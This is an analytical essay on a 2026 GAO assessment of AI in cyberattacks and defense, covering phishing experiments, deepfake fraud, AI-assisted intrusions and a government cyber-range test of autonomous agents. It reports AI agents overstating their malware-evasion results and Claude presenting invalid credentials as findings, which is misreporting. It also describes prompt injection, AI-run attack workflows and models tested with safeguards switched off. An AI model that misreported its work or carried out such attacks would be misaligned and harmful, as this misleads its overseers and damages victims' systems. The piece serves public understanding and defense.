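# The GAO's 2026 assessment of AI in cyberattacks and cyber defense

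## What the GAO report is and how it was made

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs and spending for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* on November 20, 2026. The report addresses four questions: how artificial intelligence (AI) has strengthened threat actors, meaning the people, groups and states that prepare or carry out attacks on computer systems; how defenders use AI and what they gain from it; what difficulties they face in using it; and which policies might help. GAO released a separate report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), two days earlier. For that report, GAO staff covertly tested four chatbots and obtained feasible plans for physical attacks with explosives, a drone and firearms.

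The GAO classes the study as a technology assessment, so it does not require the government or anyone else to act on AI and cybersecurity.

### Audits, assessments and the word "recommend"

Congress set up the GAO in 1921. Congress decides what the agency works on but not how it does the work or what it finds, as the GAO (2025) explained in a post about its independence. About 95 percent of the agency's work starts with either a law that orders a study or a request from committee leaders, according to another post by the GAO (2025).

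The agency is best known for audits, which often end in recommendations. In fiscal year 2026, the GAO issued 663 products and made 1,173 new recommendations. On November 19, the day before the AI study came out, a GAO report on underused federal office space recommended that the Secretary of Commerce make sure bureaus that count office attendance with a daily check-in survey follow the government's procedures for such surveys. The recommendation is numbered, and its status is "Open".

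*31 U.S.C. § 720*, a federal statute reproduced by FindLaw, requires the head of an agency that receives a GAO recommendation to state in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about it. The statement goes to the GAO and several congressional committees within 180 days of the report, and to the appropriations committees with the agency's first budget request after that. The GAO keeps each recommendation in a public database until it closes the entry as implemented or not implemented, and has found that about 75 percent are implemented over four years. It also tracks the actions it suggests to Congress, which it calls "matters for congressional consideration". The GAO (2026) counted 277 of these still open on April 9, 2026, out of more than 1,150 since 2000.

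Congress created a separate Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The GAO began doing its own technology assessments in 2002, made them a permanent function in 2008 and formed a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), a guide for the staff who write these studies, describes an assessment as a balanced analysis of how a new technology interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including effects that are indirect or slow to appear. Assessments go through the same quality controls as audits, but they rely more on outside experts and may offer policy options where an audit would often make recommendations.

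A policy option is an action that policymakers could consider. The GAO uses "policymakers" broadly, for legislatures, government agencies, organizations that set technical standards, companies and other groups. Its staff are to describe the opportunities and drawbacks of each option without ranking the whole list. Under the GAO's handbook, options endorse no course of action and are neither recommendations nor matters for Congress. Agencies therefore have no duty to reply within 180 days, since the statute covers only recommendations to the head of an agency, and there is no status to follow up. The format lets the GAO discuss steps that only a standards body or a software company could take, which a recommendation to a cabinet secretary could not directly address.

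The AI study contains 16 such options, which the GAO calls "a menu of alternatives". Some overlap in purpose but differ in severity. One would have a human approve consequential actions that an AI system initiates, while another would restrict certain kinds of AI in consequential functions until someone has certified them. A legislature could adopt either or both.

Readers can easily miss this distinction between options and recommendations. *GAO Says AI Expands Cyberattack Reach While Aiding U.S. Defenders* (2026), an EconoTimes news story published the same day as the report, correctly mentions 16 options but wrongly says that the GAO "recommended backup arrangements for critical functions". Backup arrangements are one of the options, listed as "Establish a deterministic AI fallback capability for critical cybersecurity functions". The story's examples, rule-based tools and manual procedures,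 match a footnote in which the GAO only defines "fallback". Federal agencies don't have to respond to Congress about their backup plans, though someone who read only the story might expect them to do so by next May.

### One break-in from first message to damage

The simple, invented example below introduces the few terms needed to understand the GAO's findings.

A billing clerk at a water utility gets an email that appears to come from the company's payroll service. It links to a fake login page controlled by a threat actor. This is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to reveal a secret, send money or open a harmful file. The clerk enters a username and password, giving the threat actor a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity to a computer system.

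If the utility requires only a password to log in, the threat actor can sign in as the clerk from another country. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity as well, such as a small hardware key that the clerk has to plug in, so the password alone no longer opens the account.

Suppose the utility has not done this yet. The threat actor is inside, but with only a billing clerk's permissions, which allow little more than reading invoices. To get further, the threat actor needs a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. A file server has one because nobody has installed a security update released a year ago. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses such a flaw to break in, and here it gives the threat actor an administrator's powers. The threat actor then copies the customers' bank details, locks the billing database and demands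 payment to unlock it.

The clerk's inbox, the login page and the file server are all part of the utility's attack surface, the set of points where someone can attack a system. Old equipment and forgotten accounts enlarge it, and security products can too. If the utility installs an AI assistant to read incoming email and flag suspicious messages, anyone who can email the utility can send text that makes the assistant follow the sender's instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

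The attacker in this story could use AI in two different ways. One is to use generative AI, which produces text, code, images, audio or video, to write the payroll email in fluent prose with details that suit the recipient. Generative AI could also produce a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered media that passes for a real person, such as a phone call in the voice of the clerk's manager. In both cases a human still runs the operation and uses the AI to produce materials. The attacker could instead use an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with tools and makes decisions along the way. Given the clerk's password, an agent might explore the network, find the old server, try an exploit, read the error message and try something else, with occasional human supervision or none. Systems of this kind are called "agentic AI".

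The GAO also distinguishes between deterministic and nondeterministic AI in cyber defense. Deterministic systems follow strict rules and have predictable outputs. The utility might have a rule that freezes any account that downloads more than 500 customer records in ten minutes, and the same download will trigger it every time. A nondeterministic system may respond differently to the same input. Someone who asks a generative model twice whether the clerk's midnight login looks suspicious may get a yes the first time and a no the second. This makes nondeterministic systems harder to test, because one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

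Some security software does not fit neatly under either term. An ordinary spam filter built with machine learning usually gives the same message the same score every time, so in that sense it is deterministic. But its rules come from examples rather than being written by hand, so its scores can be hard to explain, and it can still misclassify messages in ways its developers did not foresee.

### The answers and the evidence behind them

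On its first question, the GAO finds that AI magnifies familiar kinds of attacks. It makes phishing and deepfakes more convincing and attacks more precise, faster and larger in scale. Agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input are an emerging trend, which the GAO illustrates with two incidents from 2026. On the second question, it finds that defenders have used various types of AI for decades and that generative AI now adds to what they can do, for instance by searching source code for vulnerabilities and analyzing large volumes of network data. The third question is about difficulties, which mostly concern generative AI. There are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating its abilities in attack or defense, and it can expand the attack surface. Experts also pointed to data quality and privacy, cost, a shortage of skills, fragmented regulation and too little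 data sharing. In answer to the fourth question, the GAO groups its 16 options under four goals: better guidance and practice, more research, governance of AI tools throughout their use, and a stronger workforce.

GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people from agencies, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. For the policy goals, it also drew on executive orders, national strategies, federal laws and its own High Risk List. The methods it lists do not include a survey, an experiment or a statistical analysis of incidents.

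Interviews and an expert meeting are a reasonable way to find out how something works. An engineer who has investigated intrusions can explain how an agent might get from a password to a server, and one well-documented case is enough to show that the route exists. The GAO tells its staff in the handbook that interviews suit "how" and "why" questions. Interviews also leave room for follow-up questions that a fixed questionnaire would miss, and a meeting lets experts challenge one another. If people from government, industry and academia independently name the same obstacle, as several did with fragmented regulation, a legislator has some reason to take it seriously.

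Published cases and expert opinion are not enough to measure how often AI-assisted break-ins happen. If a security company publishes ten cases, calculating a rate would also require knowing how many break-ins it investigated, how hard it looked for traces of AI, and whether its customers resemble other organizations. Experts can estimate the rate, and their estimates may well be better than a layperson's, but a group of people chosen for their knowledge is not a sample of incidents. In its handbook, the GAO cautions against generalizing from interviews unless the sample was designed for that purpose, and warns that a few extreme answers can skew the results from a small group. The agency thinks expert panels and surveys may help answer "to what extent" questions, but precise estimates with a margin of error require a generalizable sample.

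Measuring the size of AI's effect is harder still, because it requires a comparison. If the water utility loses its billing database to a threat actor who used AI, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the same person would have failed without it or succeeded a week later. Researchers could test this by giving AI to half of a group of attackers in a cyber range, a simulated network for testing and training, and measuring the difference. Other GAO technology assessments have used more quantitative methods where the subject allowed. For a 2019 study of irrigation, GAO staff modeled the water use of an illustrative watershed and ran regressions on farm data. For a 2020 study of 5G networks, they analyzed responses to a questionnaire sent to 146 stakeholders. Threat actors do not answer questionnaires, and victims often have reasons not to disclose attacks, so the choice of less quantitative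 methods here is understandable.

Before publication, a GAO analyst from outside the team verifies the source of every piece of information in a draft. This guards against misquotation and invention, and is stricter than most publishers' checks. But both incidents in the study come from what the GAO describes as its "analysis of industry reporting", and checking a statement against an industry report does not show that the report is accurate. The GAO's own description of one incident includes the word "reportedly".

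EPTA, a network of technology assessment bodies that serve parliaments, lists the project in its online register with a start date of May 2026. The entry, *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, is in the future tense ("this assessment will focus on"), so it evidently predates the results. It already credits AI with "the ability to magnify the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks", and the published study repeats those words as its first and main finding. The study's first question also changed from how AI has "affected" the capabilities of threat actors to how it has "enhanced" them.

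The finding may still be correct despite these points. Six months of reading and interviews may have confirmed what the team expected, and the claim was not unusual by 2026. But these points do mean that "magnify" is best read as describing a mechanism that informed people agree on. The GAO doesn't quantify the effect, so readers who want a number have to look to incident data and experiments.

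## How AI changes phishing and deepfake fraud

The GAO says AI makes it possible to create "high-quality content for phishing and deepfakes". Researchers can test the phishing part of this claim by sending people harmless imitations and counting how many click. In two recent experiments, personalized emails written by AI drew far more clicks than ordinary mass phishing. They did no better than emails written by skilled humans, and in the larger experiment they did much worse. AI has more clearly lowered the price of personalized emails, which now cost a few cents each.

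### From choosing a victim to collecting the money

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) automated most of the work of spear phishing in a test on the staff of a German university.

The team needed little AI to choose its targets. It collected staff email addresses from public web pages and found personal information online for 4,010 of 7,741 employees. A threat actor who has to spend time on each email must pick the most promising targets, but the team could write to nearly everyone it had found information about.

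A program searched the web for each address, and a language model condensed the results into a short profile. In another experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, an automated tool built by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) produced accurate profiles in 88 percent of cases. But at the university, 6.3 percent of the people with the longest profiles clicked, compared with more than 12 percent of the others. The model tended to paraphrase long profiles into vaguer emails, though people with a large public presence may also be more careful.

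Another model then wrote the email. The whole process took about 45 seconds and cost $0.03 per person, while a human doing the same job had seven minutes. AI arguably adds more to speech than to writing, because con artists could always write a good email but few could imitate a particular chief executive on the phone.

Following up with victims matters most in frauds that take weeks, such as fake investment schemes. Scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia have relied on trafficked people for much of this work.

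AI helps least with collecting the stolen money, which still has to reach an account that the threat actor can empty before a bank freezes it. In 2025, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds handled 3,900 incidents and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved. In one incident, an older person in Missouri had received false instructions to wire over $1.3 million for a property. The receiving account belonged to the victim of a different scam, who had orders to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

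### When a message is worth sending

On average, a fraudulent message pays when

p × V > c

where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is what a successful fraud brings in and c is the cost of the message. The smallest victim worth targeting is therefore c divided by p.

If a phishing message costs $20 and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the attacker profits on average only when the victim is worth more than $200. If AI cuts the cost to $0.10, that threshold falls to $1, even though the message is no more convincing. The GAO's earlier paper, *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, cites an academic study in which AI could reduce the cost of phishing by more than 95 percent. A 95 percent cut would lower the $200 threshold to $10.

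A success rate of 10 percent is a high estimate, because p counts only people who lose money, and most people who click don't lose any. The table below uses the costs and click rates from the university study, plus two invented figures, $30 an hour for a human writer's time and one theft per 100 clicks.

| | AI-written email | Human-written email |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.03 | $3.50 |
| Click rate | 10.0% | 24.2% |
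| Chance of a theft | 0.10% | 0.24% |
| Smallest victim worth targeting | $30 | about $1,450 |

On these numbers, human-written phishing still earns more per target than AI-written phishing once a victim is worth about $2,400. AI makes it worthwhile to target the many victims worth less than that. The formula leaves out the work of answering replies and moving the money, and the risk of arrest, so the real thresholds are higher.

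In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects AI to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and at a larger scale without fundamentally changing their goals.

### What the experiments measured

Czybik and colleagues ran their test as part of the university's regular phishing training. Staff received a general warning, and a week later the researchers began sending each person one of four kinds of email over the next two weeks. Of the 3,310 people who received an AI-personalized email, 330 (10.0 percent) clicked. A senior security researcher wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, and 24 of the 99 people who received one (24.2 percent) clicked. Generic emails, with the same text for everyone, had click rates of 3.7 percent when AI wrote them and 4.1 percent when humans did. AI's fluent prose gave no visible advantage in the generic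 emails, but one was a survey invitation and the other a password reset, which may also have affected the click rates.

The paper concludes that AI personalization almost triples the click rate compared with generic phishing. Part of that gap arises because everyone who got a personalized email had information about them online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have such information, and about 6 percent of them clicked, with subgroups ranging from 3.3 to 7.6 percent. Among comparable people, then, personalization less than doubled the click rate. This estimate is rough because each subgroup had only about 100 people.

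The human result is also imprecise, since it comes from 99 emails by one expert. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34 percent, but even 17 percent is well above the AI's rate. The team mostly used small models on its own hardware, and a commercial chatbot produced better profiles in a side trial. The advance warning probably also lowered the click rates.

Heiding and colleagues found that AI-written phishing emails drew clicks about as often as those written by human experts. They sent four kinds of email to 101 participants. The click rate was 12 percent for ordinary scam emails, 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI emails and 56 percent for AI emails with human help. The groups averaged 25 people, so one person's click changes a group's rate by about four points, and the experiment could easily have missed a sizable difference between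 AI and human experts in either direction.

An older experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared emails by GPT-4 with ones that people wrote using a set of persuasion rules. Click rates among its 112 participants reached 44 percent for the GPT-4 emails and 79 percent for the human ones. AI may therefore have caught up with skilled writers by 2024, when Heiding and colleagues first posted their results. Neither of the recent experiments tested a model from late 2026, and current models may well do better.

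Click rates also depend heavily on the story in the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing simulations, describes a field experiment with 7,225 undergraduates. When the email contained a threat about course registration, 37.3 percent of recipients clicked, compared with an average of 13.3 percent across all versions. That difference is larger than the one AI personalization made at the university, so comparing click rates across experiments makes little sense.

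Some widely repeated figures are cited without these limits. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report 2025 put the click rate at 54 percent for AI emails and 12 percent for conventional ones, according to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*. These figures match the results of Heiding and colleagues and probably come from their experiment. If so, the 12 percent is the click rate for untargeted scam emails, and the comparison omits emails written by human experts, which also reached 54 percent. Microsoft (2026) later wrote of a "450% increase in click-through rates", but a rise from 12 to 54 percent is an increase of 350 percent.

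### Deepfake fraud and reported losses

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence." Prosecutors say the group imitated the voices or images of executives and of lawyers at major firms between 2024 and 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). Police in Spain and the UK arrested the men, who await extradition and are presumed innocent.

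*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one attempt from the indictment. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive. It mentioned a confidential deal, included a nondisclosure agreement and named an outside lawyer to call. The fake lawyer had a handwritten script. If the employee asked whether any colleagues had signed the agreement, the lawyer was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. The employee authorized a wire, but the bank's back office stopped it. Prosecutors say the group wanted about $2.85 million.

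The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies. Even if it targeted 9,000, it took an average of more than $14,000 per company approached, enough to pay for many hours of human work. Fraud on this scale would be profitable without cheap AI. AI contributed the imitation, and much of the rest was ordinary deception.

In an earlier case, an employee of a multinational engineering group transferred about $25 million after seeing deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, according to Oliver Wyman's *The Generative AI Cyber Threat*.

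Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2025, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of that. In the table, business email compromise means fraud in which someone poses as a company's executive or business partner to redirect a payment.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
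| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The AI-related figures are probably too low because, as the FBI points out, many victims do not realize that AI wrote an email or produced a voice. Only 135 complaints of business email compromise mentioned AI. The New York case alone allegedly involved $129 million, more than four times the total for those complaints, although that sum was spread over about two years and perhaps several countries. However, some of these frauds might have succeeded without AI.

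The FBI's totals for all cases, with or without AI, don't depend on anyone recognizing that AI was used. Losses from business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Complaints about phishing and spoofing fell from about 299,000 to 192,000 over the same period. These numbers show no surge comparable to the click rates in the experiments, though better defenses or changes in reporting could be hiding an effect of AI. Losses from investment fraud did grow quickly, from $4.57 billion to $8.65 billion, but the FBI's data don't show how much of that growth is due to AI.

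The click rate on phishing messages is a poor guide to losses because a click is only the start of a theft. The victim must then enter a credential, the login system must accept it, the account must lead to something valuable, and a payment must go through. If most attacks fail at one of these later steps, doubling the number of clicks may add little to losses.

### Defenses that work on a perfect message

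When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails against the university's commercial spam filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. Newer AI filters may do better. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the first version of the 101-person study, a language model recognized well over 90 percent of phishing emails with few false alarms. Some messages will still get through, so defenses that work even if the recipient believes the message are more dependable.

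One defense is phishing-resistant login. Many forms of multi-factor authentication rely on a code that the user types in, and a fake login page can pass the code to the real site before it expires. Microsoft has described a criminal service that rents out ready-made login pages for such attacks. Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent them because the device holds a separate secret for each site and responds only to the address where the user registered it. A fake page at another address gets nothing usable, however convincing it looks. The protection is weaker if the organization lets users fall back on a texted code, and it doesn't stop someone from persuading an employee to send money.

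The equivalent for payments is to confirm the request through a separate channel, such as by calling the executive or supplier on a number already in the company's records. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank already had a warning about the account and asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. The instructions were false, and the sending bank recalled the wire.

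In the New York case, the email told the employee which lawyer to call, which is why the phone number has to come from the company's own records. The email also gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues. A rule requiring a call only when something seems suspicious would probably have failed, because the employee was convinced enough to authorize the payment. A company can instead require confirmation of every new account number and every transfer above a set amount, though this would delay some legitimate payments.

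## How AI speeds up break-ins

The GAO's two examples of AI-assisted attacks look less dramatic in the company reports they seem to come from. In the first, a person with limited skills used AI to get into hundreds of firewalls, but only ones with weak passwords. In the second, AI agents tested malware (malicious software) in a lab while people directed the work.

Attacks carried out mostly by AI agents have since increased, according to the UK government, though they still rely on familiar weaknesses. The best evidence that AI can navigate a well-defended network on its own comes from a British government test, with results announced in December 2026.

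### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

In the February incident, according to the GAO, a threat actor with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack and "reportedly" got into several devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The GAO names no company, but the date and details match AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post about an investigation by Amazon's security staff.

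Between January 11 and February 18, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. A firewall controls which traffic passes between an organization's network and the internet. Anyone on the internet could reach these devices' management pages, which required only a password to log in. The attacker searched for such pages and tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls' code.

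Each firewall's settings file contained more passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker used AI to write scripts that extracted this information, then used the passwords to enter internal networks. At several organizations, the attacker copied the complete database of credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which can be a step toward ransomware, an attack that locks data until the victim pays.

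One AI service wrote most of the tools and plans, including step-by-step instructions with time estimates and expected success rates. A second helped when the attacker got stuck inside a network. In one case, the attacker submitted the full layout of a victim's network and working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach more systems.

The plans worked only against easy targets. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because victims had installed security updates or closed off a service. When an attempt failed, the attacker could not work out why or adapt the method, and usually moved on to another victim. In the notes, the attacker conceded that one organization's most important systems were "well-protected".

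The attack targeted more than 600 devices, far more than the GAO's "several devices" suggests. The GAO also says the passwords came from past incidents, but Amazon says only that they were commonly reused ones. Amazon rates the attacker's skill without AI as low to medium, slightly higher than the GAO's "low-skill level".

Amazon had unusually good evidence of what the attacker did, because the attacker had left plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could access. A more careful attacker would have been harder to study, so this case may not be typical. Amazon's judgment that an attack of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team is less certain, because guessing passwords on a huge scale does not require generative AI. In 2016, malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying a short list of factory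 passwords. AI probably helped more after the attacker got in, because each network was different and required new scripts and plans, though many attempts failed at that stage.

### A malware lab with AI agents

In the June incident, a threat actor used AI agents to check whether malware could get past security products. The GAO's description closely follows *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, a post by the British security company Sophos. In both accounts, the agents read published security research, picked out attack techniques, matched them to a standard catalog, tried them in a test environment and reported the results.

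Sophos discovered the lab after malicious files set off alerts on an unfamiliar computer registered under a customer's account. The attacker had set up several virtual machines, which are simulated computers. One ran Sophos' security product, another ran a product from its competitor CrowdStrike, and a third had no such protection, so it served as a control. The security products had probably stopped any malware that failed only on the two protected machines, while malware that failed on all three was probably broken.

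One agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. A second agent tested the malware, and the rest did supporting work such as writing documentation and setting up machines. The project produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 techniques. Sophos linked the work to known ransomware attacks and data theft.

At first the agents reported that most attempts failed. After several rounds of changes, they reported that nearly all the modules got past the security products. But Sophos found that the lab's test records do not necessarily support this, and it could not explain the discrepancy. Sophos has a commercial reason to doubt that malware can evade its product. Still, it published the agents' claims along with its doubts, and AI agents have overstated their results in other attacks.

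The GAO doesn't mention these doubts or Sophos' main conclusion, that "humans drove the workflow". People reviewed the results and steered the next round of work. The attacker's program for exploring a victim's network looked more autonomous, but it chose each step from a fixed list of actions and did not use a language model to decide what to do.

In the GAO's February example, a person ran the attack with AI-written plans and tools. In its June example, agents attacked test machines. Neither shows an agent carrying out several stages of an attack on a real victim. The GAO accurately presents both as examples of "AI-leveraged" attacks, but they come directly after its sentence about agents that attack with "minimal human input", so readers could easily take them as evidence for that trend.

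### Degrees of autonomy

The word "autonomous" can describe anything from a program that runs overnight to an agent that plans a whole attack. The table lists four degrees of autonomy, based on who makes the decisions.

| Degree of autonomy | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Writes code, plans or messages on request | Carry out the attack |
| Fixed automation | Runs preset steps and chooses among preset options | Design the steps and start the program |
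| Supervised agent | Chooses and carries out most steps | Pick targets, approve important steps and correct mistakes |
| Unsupervised agent | Works from a goal to a finished attack | Set the goal |

The February attacker relied on AI assistance and used fixed automation to search for firewalls. The June lab used supervised agents, but only for testing. The GAO's phrase "minimal human input" could describe either supervised or unsupervised agents.

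The best-known account of supervised agents attacking real organizations is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected credentials and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

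That percentage is a poor measure of who was in control. An agent may send thousands of requests while a person makes only one decision, but a decision about which company to attack matters more than any single request. The percentage also doesn't measure how well the AI did its share. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

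Several security researchers were skeptical. Kevin Beaumont criticized Anthropic for not publishing technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other organizations could search for in their own records. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more useful work out of the models than everyone else. Critics also pointed out that the attackers mostly used common, freely available tools. Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, which is good evidence for the division of labor, but outsiders could not check its account. Later government warnings about similar attacks make the general story more believable but don't confirm Anthropic's figures.

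Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI agents using models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents show that an agent can break into a real system without a person choosing it as a target, but not that it could get past good defenses.

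### Official warnings in late 2026

Within about two months, governments changed how they described the threat. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and UK, warned that the most advanced AI could transform attack and defense within months. Software companies then released security updates at record rates. But according to Martin, observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks as of September 22.

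On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations in several sectors had reported attacks that used agentic frameworks, software packages that let a language model operate hacking tools. Developers originally made these frameworks for authorized security tests. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

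The NCSC found that these agents search more thoroughly than people working without them, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they used were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents are also easy to detect because they generate so much activity, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

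On December 5, the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), about campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world, including government and law enforcement agencies. The attackers used AI to speed up several phases, from exploring a target to copying its data. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a short news summary, so the AI systems are supervised agents in the table's terms.

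ThreatRoundup also gives figures on a framework that the FBI singled out. Its developers released it in July, and attackers were using it by August. A code-sharing site removed the original copy on October 8, but this did little to stop the framework from spreading. Researchers who searched the internet up to November 24 found 8,427 control panels for it, about 90 percent of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers rather than attackers.

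None of these warnings includes a count of attacks, and the FBI named no victims. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Part of the reported rise could come from investigators looking harder. On November 13, eleven days before the NCSC's post, the FBI published guidance on how to recognize one of the frameworks. Organizations with such guidance will recognize AI in attacks that they would previously have blamed on ordinary scripts.

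The signs that investigators rely on to identify AI use are also imperfect. The FBI lists very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found credentials, but a conventional script can be just as fast. Sensible changes to failed requests point more strongly to a language model, though a well-written script can make some of them too.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the earlier rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't show how many. The number of separate attacks could also be smaller, because when a company that stores data for many clients is breached, each client may file a report. Even so, a jump this large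 is difficult to explain by better recognition of AI alone, because organizations have to report a breach whether or not they think AI played a part.

### A test on a hardened network

Tests can avoid some of these problems because the testers know which model carried out the attack and whether it succeeded. On December 1, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced results from Zero Energy, its most difficult cyber range so far. The range simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

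The AI Security Institute's earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, had weak defenses and a route the institute had deliberately left for the model to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses and no deliberate way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

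The table shows how three OpenAI models did in the institute's tests. The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

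A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a technical fault. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, figures that many headlines used. Some coverage compared that time with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building the test is a different task from passing it, so the comparison does not show how much faster the model was than a human attacker.

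Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network, though its true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 74 percent. Every run used the same network, so the model's success rate on other networks is even less certain.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. At a real company, someone might notice the attack during the 15 hours it usually took and disconnect the affected machines. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage while defenders responded. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

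A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials but effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. In the earlier water utility example, this would be like starting on the internal network without the billing clerk's password. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can get in from outside. The next version will test the two separately.

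The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but the public gets a more restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky security work and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

Some of the test's limits made the task easier, but others may have hidden what the models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, and the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*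 (2026). But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic security standards. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

### Speed, scale, skill and novelty

The GAO groups faster, larger and more precise attacks under one finding, but the evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

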